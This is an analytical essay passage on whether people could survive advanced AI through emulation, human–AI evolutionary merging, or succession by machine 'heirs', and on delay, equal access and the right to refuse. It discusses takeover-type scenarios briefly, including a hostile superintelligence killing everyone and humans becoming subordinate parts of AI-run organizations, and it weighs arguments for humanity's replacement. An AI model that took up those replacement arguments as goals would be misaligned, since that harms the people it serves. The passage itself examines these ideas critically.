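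If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would also mean deaths that it could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of a population of eight billion. Suppose a friendly superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, and a hostile one would kill everybody. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of the hostile outcome by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to lower it by about 15 points.

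The assumption is very optimistic about superintelligence, since even perfect medicines would take time to develop and distribute, and some deaths would still occur. A more realistic figure would make delay easier to justify. Counting future generations would too, because they would lose nothing from a 20-year delay but would never exist if humanity died out. But a person who is already 80 would probably die before the cures arrived if there were a 20-year pause.

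## Whether those who joined would still be human

Waiting for emulation, or pausing AI until people have enhanced themselves, makes sense only if the emulated or enhanced beings count as survivors. That depends on what has to survive: human bodies, particular persons, descendants, or human values such as kindness and curiosity. The table applies each standard to three imaginary futures.

| Future | Bodies | Persons | Descendants | Values |
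|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody lives on as an emulation | No | Disputed | Only if emulations count | Yes, at first |
| People keep their bodies, but AI makes their decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| People die childless, and machines carry on their culture | No | No | Only if machines count | Perhaps |

A biologist would call the first future an extinction because no living *Homo sapiens* would remain. A cancer patient who woke up in a computer with her memories intact might call it a rescue. In the second future, billions of people are alive and healthy, but someone who cares most about human freedom could think it the worst of the three.

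### Replacing a brain piece by piece

To determine whether a person could survive emulation, Chalmers asks whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Some philosophers think only living tissue can produce consciousness. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer organized like a brain would be conscious too. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

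Suppose that tiny devices replace a woman's neurons one at a time, and that each device does exactly what its neuron did. Her behavior stays the same, so she still tells her friends that she enjoys music. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. It might fade, but then at some stage she would hear half the music and sincerely report hearing all of it, while reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds it by far the most plausible that her consciousness would stay, and concludes that a brain made entirely of these devices would be conscious.

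An opponent can reply that people do make mistakes of this kind. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. But the damage may also affect their judgment, whereas the woman's brain works as well as ever. A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only perfect replacements, not an emulation with errors or one that cannot learn, like the simulated worm of the last section.

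Being conscious is not enough to make someone the same person, because an identical twin is conscious too. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, whose brain is replaced with silicon at 1 percent a month for 100 months. Replacing 1 percent of a brain does not seem to turn Dave into somebody else, and if no single step does so, the man at the end is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say which step killed him. If each step replaced only one neuron and one of those steps could kill him, the ordinary death of a neuron might kill a person too. Chalmers thinks that people could survive such a process at least as well as they survive the passing of many years, and he sees no reason in principle why it couldn't take only hours.

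Copying creates the main difficulty. If a machine uploads Dave by scanning his brain without harming it, there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn the copy into Dave.

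Some philosophers think that gradual replacement has the same problem. Suppose that each device also sends a record of its neuron to a second computer. After 100 months there are two identical minds, one in Dave's skull and one elsewhere. If only the pattern matters, they have equal claims to be Dave. The mind in the skull has a better claim only if an unbroken process matters too. Chalmers does give great weight to continuous consciousness.

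Small steps can also add up to a large change, especially if people keep enhancing themselves after leaving their brains. Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete redesign if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. But if each upgrade preserves 98 percent of the original person's remaining memories and aims, only about 13 percent are left after 100 upgrades. People change in a similar way over an ordinary lifetime, and a woman of 80 has few of the aims she had at five. Keeping pace with machines could produce that much change in a few years, and the change could continue after that.

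In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped this debate, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care about the links of memory, character and intention in survival, rather than identity. In one of his examples, the two halves of a brain go on living in separate bodies. The two resulting people cannot both be the original, since they are different from each other, but each has these links to the original. On his view, Dave has almost as much reason to care about DigiDave's future as about his own, whatever name the law gives DigiDave.

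Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reaches a related conclusion by distinguishing a type from a token. If a fire destroys one printed copy of a novel, that token is gone, but the type, the novel itself, still exists. Walker accepts that uploading loses the particular person and keeps the type, and he thinks it may still be worthwhile. Somebody who would otherwise die within a week may well agree, but a healthy person of 30 would give up much more for the same result.

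Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being replaced by an exact copy. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and 31 percent that the traveler dies. Among those who think psychological links make someone the same person, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who think the living body does.

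Gradual replacement has the best claim to preserve a person, but it is unlikely to come first, since it would require devices to stand in for every neuron inside a living head. The quickest route in the last section was a scan that destroys the brain. Chalmers would hesitate before undergoing such a scan, though he would happily accept gradual replacement. People who insisted on gradual replacement would probably have a much longer follower's lag than people who shared Parfit's view.

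### Mitochondria and the price of joining

There is a biological precedent for joining without leaving the body. The complex cells of animals and plants began as a partnership between two simpler microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how unequal the partnership became. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the energy. Few organisms have left more descendants than this bacterium, since nearly every animal, plant and fungus depends on mitochondria, but it lost almost all its independence. Mitochondria cannot live on their own, and those in humans have only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands.

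Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality. Units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one, and natural selection then acts on the whole. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, asked in PNAS in 2025 whether this could happen to humans and AI. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces their opening, in which they imagine an AI spread through society that advises people, learns from them and comes to shape them. It would not need to copy itself, but it would probably rewrite its own code in response to events around it.

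The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists as early signs that AI already influences whom people marry, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and that people increasingly rely on it to remember and decide. In the future it describes, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the center for information. Hochberg comments that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable kinds of life. That stability belongs to the whole, however, and a person may reasonably ask what would happen to the people who became its parts.

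#### The conditions

For humans and AI to evolve together into a new kind of individual, human–AI pairs would have to differ from one another, reproduce as pairs, and pass their way of working together to their offspring. Heavy use of AI would not be enough. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple law could bring this about by requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit the contents of their parents' devices as well as their genes.

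Rainey illustrates the effect with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and one green, which researchers mixed in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the mixtures and used samples of the other half to start new ones. When they picked the wells to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both strains persisted when they kept the wells closest to an even mix.

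This result is encouraging for people, who would be the slower partner, because selection on pairs can protect a partner that would lose a direct contest. But in the experiment, someone kept choosing the even mixtures. Rainey expects that the partners would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves. Models of such communities support this expectation, though the experiment did not test it.

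His 2026 paper separates three cases. A permanent AI system that never reproduces can change how people evolve, but it does not form a new individual with them. AI systems that reproduce on their own could become partners of humans, as the two microbes did, but the partners' interests might diverge. In his view, AI that children inherit from their parents is the clearest candidate for forming a new individual with humans. He warns that those who start a transition may not end up in charge. People could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they invented the AI.

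#### The replies

Specialists treat the idea with caution. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, by the editors of the journal issue that included Rainey's 2023 paper, places this line of enquiry among the more speculative ones. Schönfeldt writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI could come under this kind of selection at all.

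Selection on families would also be far too slow to matter in a takeoff, because it works over many human generations, but companies could change much faster. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff there. The copies would be something like offspring, and competition could favor the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Those companies would probably hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions. This would not require anyone to be born, so it is the version most relevant to people now alive.

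Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that the parts of a new evolutionary individual need not think as one mind. Shi, a language researcher, describes five levels of integration, from using a tool to sharing a system of memory and judgment in which a person's recollections change the machine's records and those records change what the person later recalls. A navigation system remains an external aid even if the driver is helpless without it. Shi finds that such aids are common today but that the highest level is "not established". Joining, in the sense used here, means that a person's own abilities rise. A mitochondrion powers an animal without sharing its intelligence, and a person could likewise be a necessary part of a very capable human–AI organization and understand no more than before.

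### Machines as heirs

Even if people do not survive as persons or as partners, some writers find comfort in the machines that would succeed them. Moravec called these machines "mind children". Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, imagined mind children who think a million times faster than people. Parents seldom feel defeated when their children outdo them. People pass on most of what makes one century different from the last, such as science and laws, through teaching rather than genes, and machines could learn all of it. A supporter of succession would say that if the machines also lived longer and happier lives, the world would contain more of what makes human life good.

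The AI researcher Ben Goertzel follows this reasoning to its conclusion before backing away from it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he worries that maximizing happiness alone would lead to a universe of pure pleasure without minds or variety. He therefore adds growth as a second aim, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a universe run for happiness and growth would probably have no place for humans, who are so far from the greatest possible happiness that they are "basically begging to be transcended".

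Critics of succession have several objections, and better heirs would answer some of them:

- The people alive at the time would lose their lives. Human children normally outlive their parents without killing them, but in a fast takeoff the heirs would arrive while nearly everyone was still in good health.
- The heirs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be flourishing. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement is less help here, because it begins with a conscious human brain, and a machine built from scratch need not resemble one.
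- The heirs might not share human values. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky gives first importance to preserving what he calls "humaneness".
- Humanity might be irreplaceable. A person who loses a friend does not get over it because a more interesting stranger moves in next door.

If people freely chose to have no children, died of old age, and left behind conscious machines with the best human values, only the objection about irreplaceability would remain. A supporter of succession could say that nobody would be left to miss humanity. A critic could answer that the destruction of an ancient forest is a loss even if nobody ever visits it. Evidence cannot settle this disagreement, and Goertzel himself thinks that reason can test how well a rule serves a basic value but cannot choose the value. In Moravec's marsupial passage, however, people die because they can no longer afford to live, so the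 first objection applies in full.

Goertzel responds by adding a third aim, choice, and calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. He thinks people should be free to choose stagnation over growth, or even unhappiness over happiness. But he does not make this freedom absolute, because the wishes of different beings conflict. When they do, he favors the being whose choice would produce more happiness and growth in the universe.

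This exception could remove most of the protection. Suppose a village wants to keep its valley, and machines could use it to run a million happy and fast-growing minds. Under Goertzel's rule, the machines would get the valley. The villagers' freedom would be safe only where nobody had a better use for their land, and a superintelligence could probably find one for most land. To protect people who decline to grow, the guarantee would have to hold even when breaking it would increase total happiness.

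### Unequal access and the right to refuse

Some people joining first is more likely than everybody or nobody joining, since the chips expected by the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations. Even once there were enough chips for eight billion, the first 5,000 could fill every place by making 1.6 million copies of themselves each, and they would win every election if each copy had a vote.

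Those who joined might then become the superior competitor facing the rest. They could be closer rivals than machines, since enhanced people who kept their bodies would want the same houses, farmland and public offices as everybody else, making their overlap with other people nearly complete in the competition model. They would also have parents, friends and children among those who had not joined, which gives them a reason for restraint that a machine may lack. That reason would weaken over the generations, particularly for emulations, which could not have children with other people, as some Neanderthals did with modern humans.

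Falling prices would help late joiners only if they fell quickly. If running one emulation cost $400 million a year at first and the price dropped to a third each year, it would take about ten and a half years to reach $4,000. People who waited for that price would lag behind early joiners by that many years, just as human enhancement lags behind AI. Early joiners would be ahead by a factor of about four if they doubled their abilities every five years, but by a factor of about three billion if they doubled them every four months, in which case cheap access would come far too late to make anyone equal.

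Universal access would therefore require governments to subsidize the method, reserve enough computing power for people still waiting, and limit how fast early joiners could run, copy or upgrade themselves until the others caught up. The method would also have to work for everyone, and genetic scores based mainly on people of European ancestry do not. Some people would die while waiting. Chalmers mentions that they could have their brains frozen, or hope that a later superintelligence would rebuild them from scans, letters and recordings. But freezing already costs money, rebuilding someone raises the same doubts as copying them, and he notes that our successors might not want to rebuild everybody.

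A right to refuse would need different protections. The easiest would be a law against forcing people to join. People who refused would also need lasting protection for their property, like anyone else who did not keep pace, and courts, schools and hospitals that an unenhanced person could still use. The right would also have to cover people who joined and later wanted to stop. Shi recommends that users keep the power to reject or delete what a machine has stored for them, which would make stopping easier, but a destructive brain scan could not be undone.

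The two aims can conflict. A government might try to be fair by giving every child an AI system loaded with the parents' data. If it made the system compulsory, the law would be almost exactly the one that Rainey says would turn humans and AI into a single unit of selection. He fears that a state or a religious group could use such a law to bias people's behavior toward its own goals. Universal access would therefore have to be optional, and suppliers would have to have no control over the devices.

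Refusal is harder to arrange for children, because someone else has to choose for them. If parents edit an embryo's genes, the child cannot reverse the decision. If they refuse enhancement, the child can still choose it as an adult, provided that a method that works in adults exists by then and the child can afford it.
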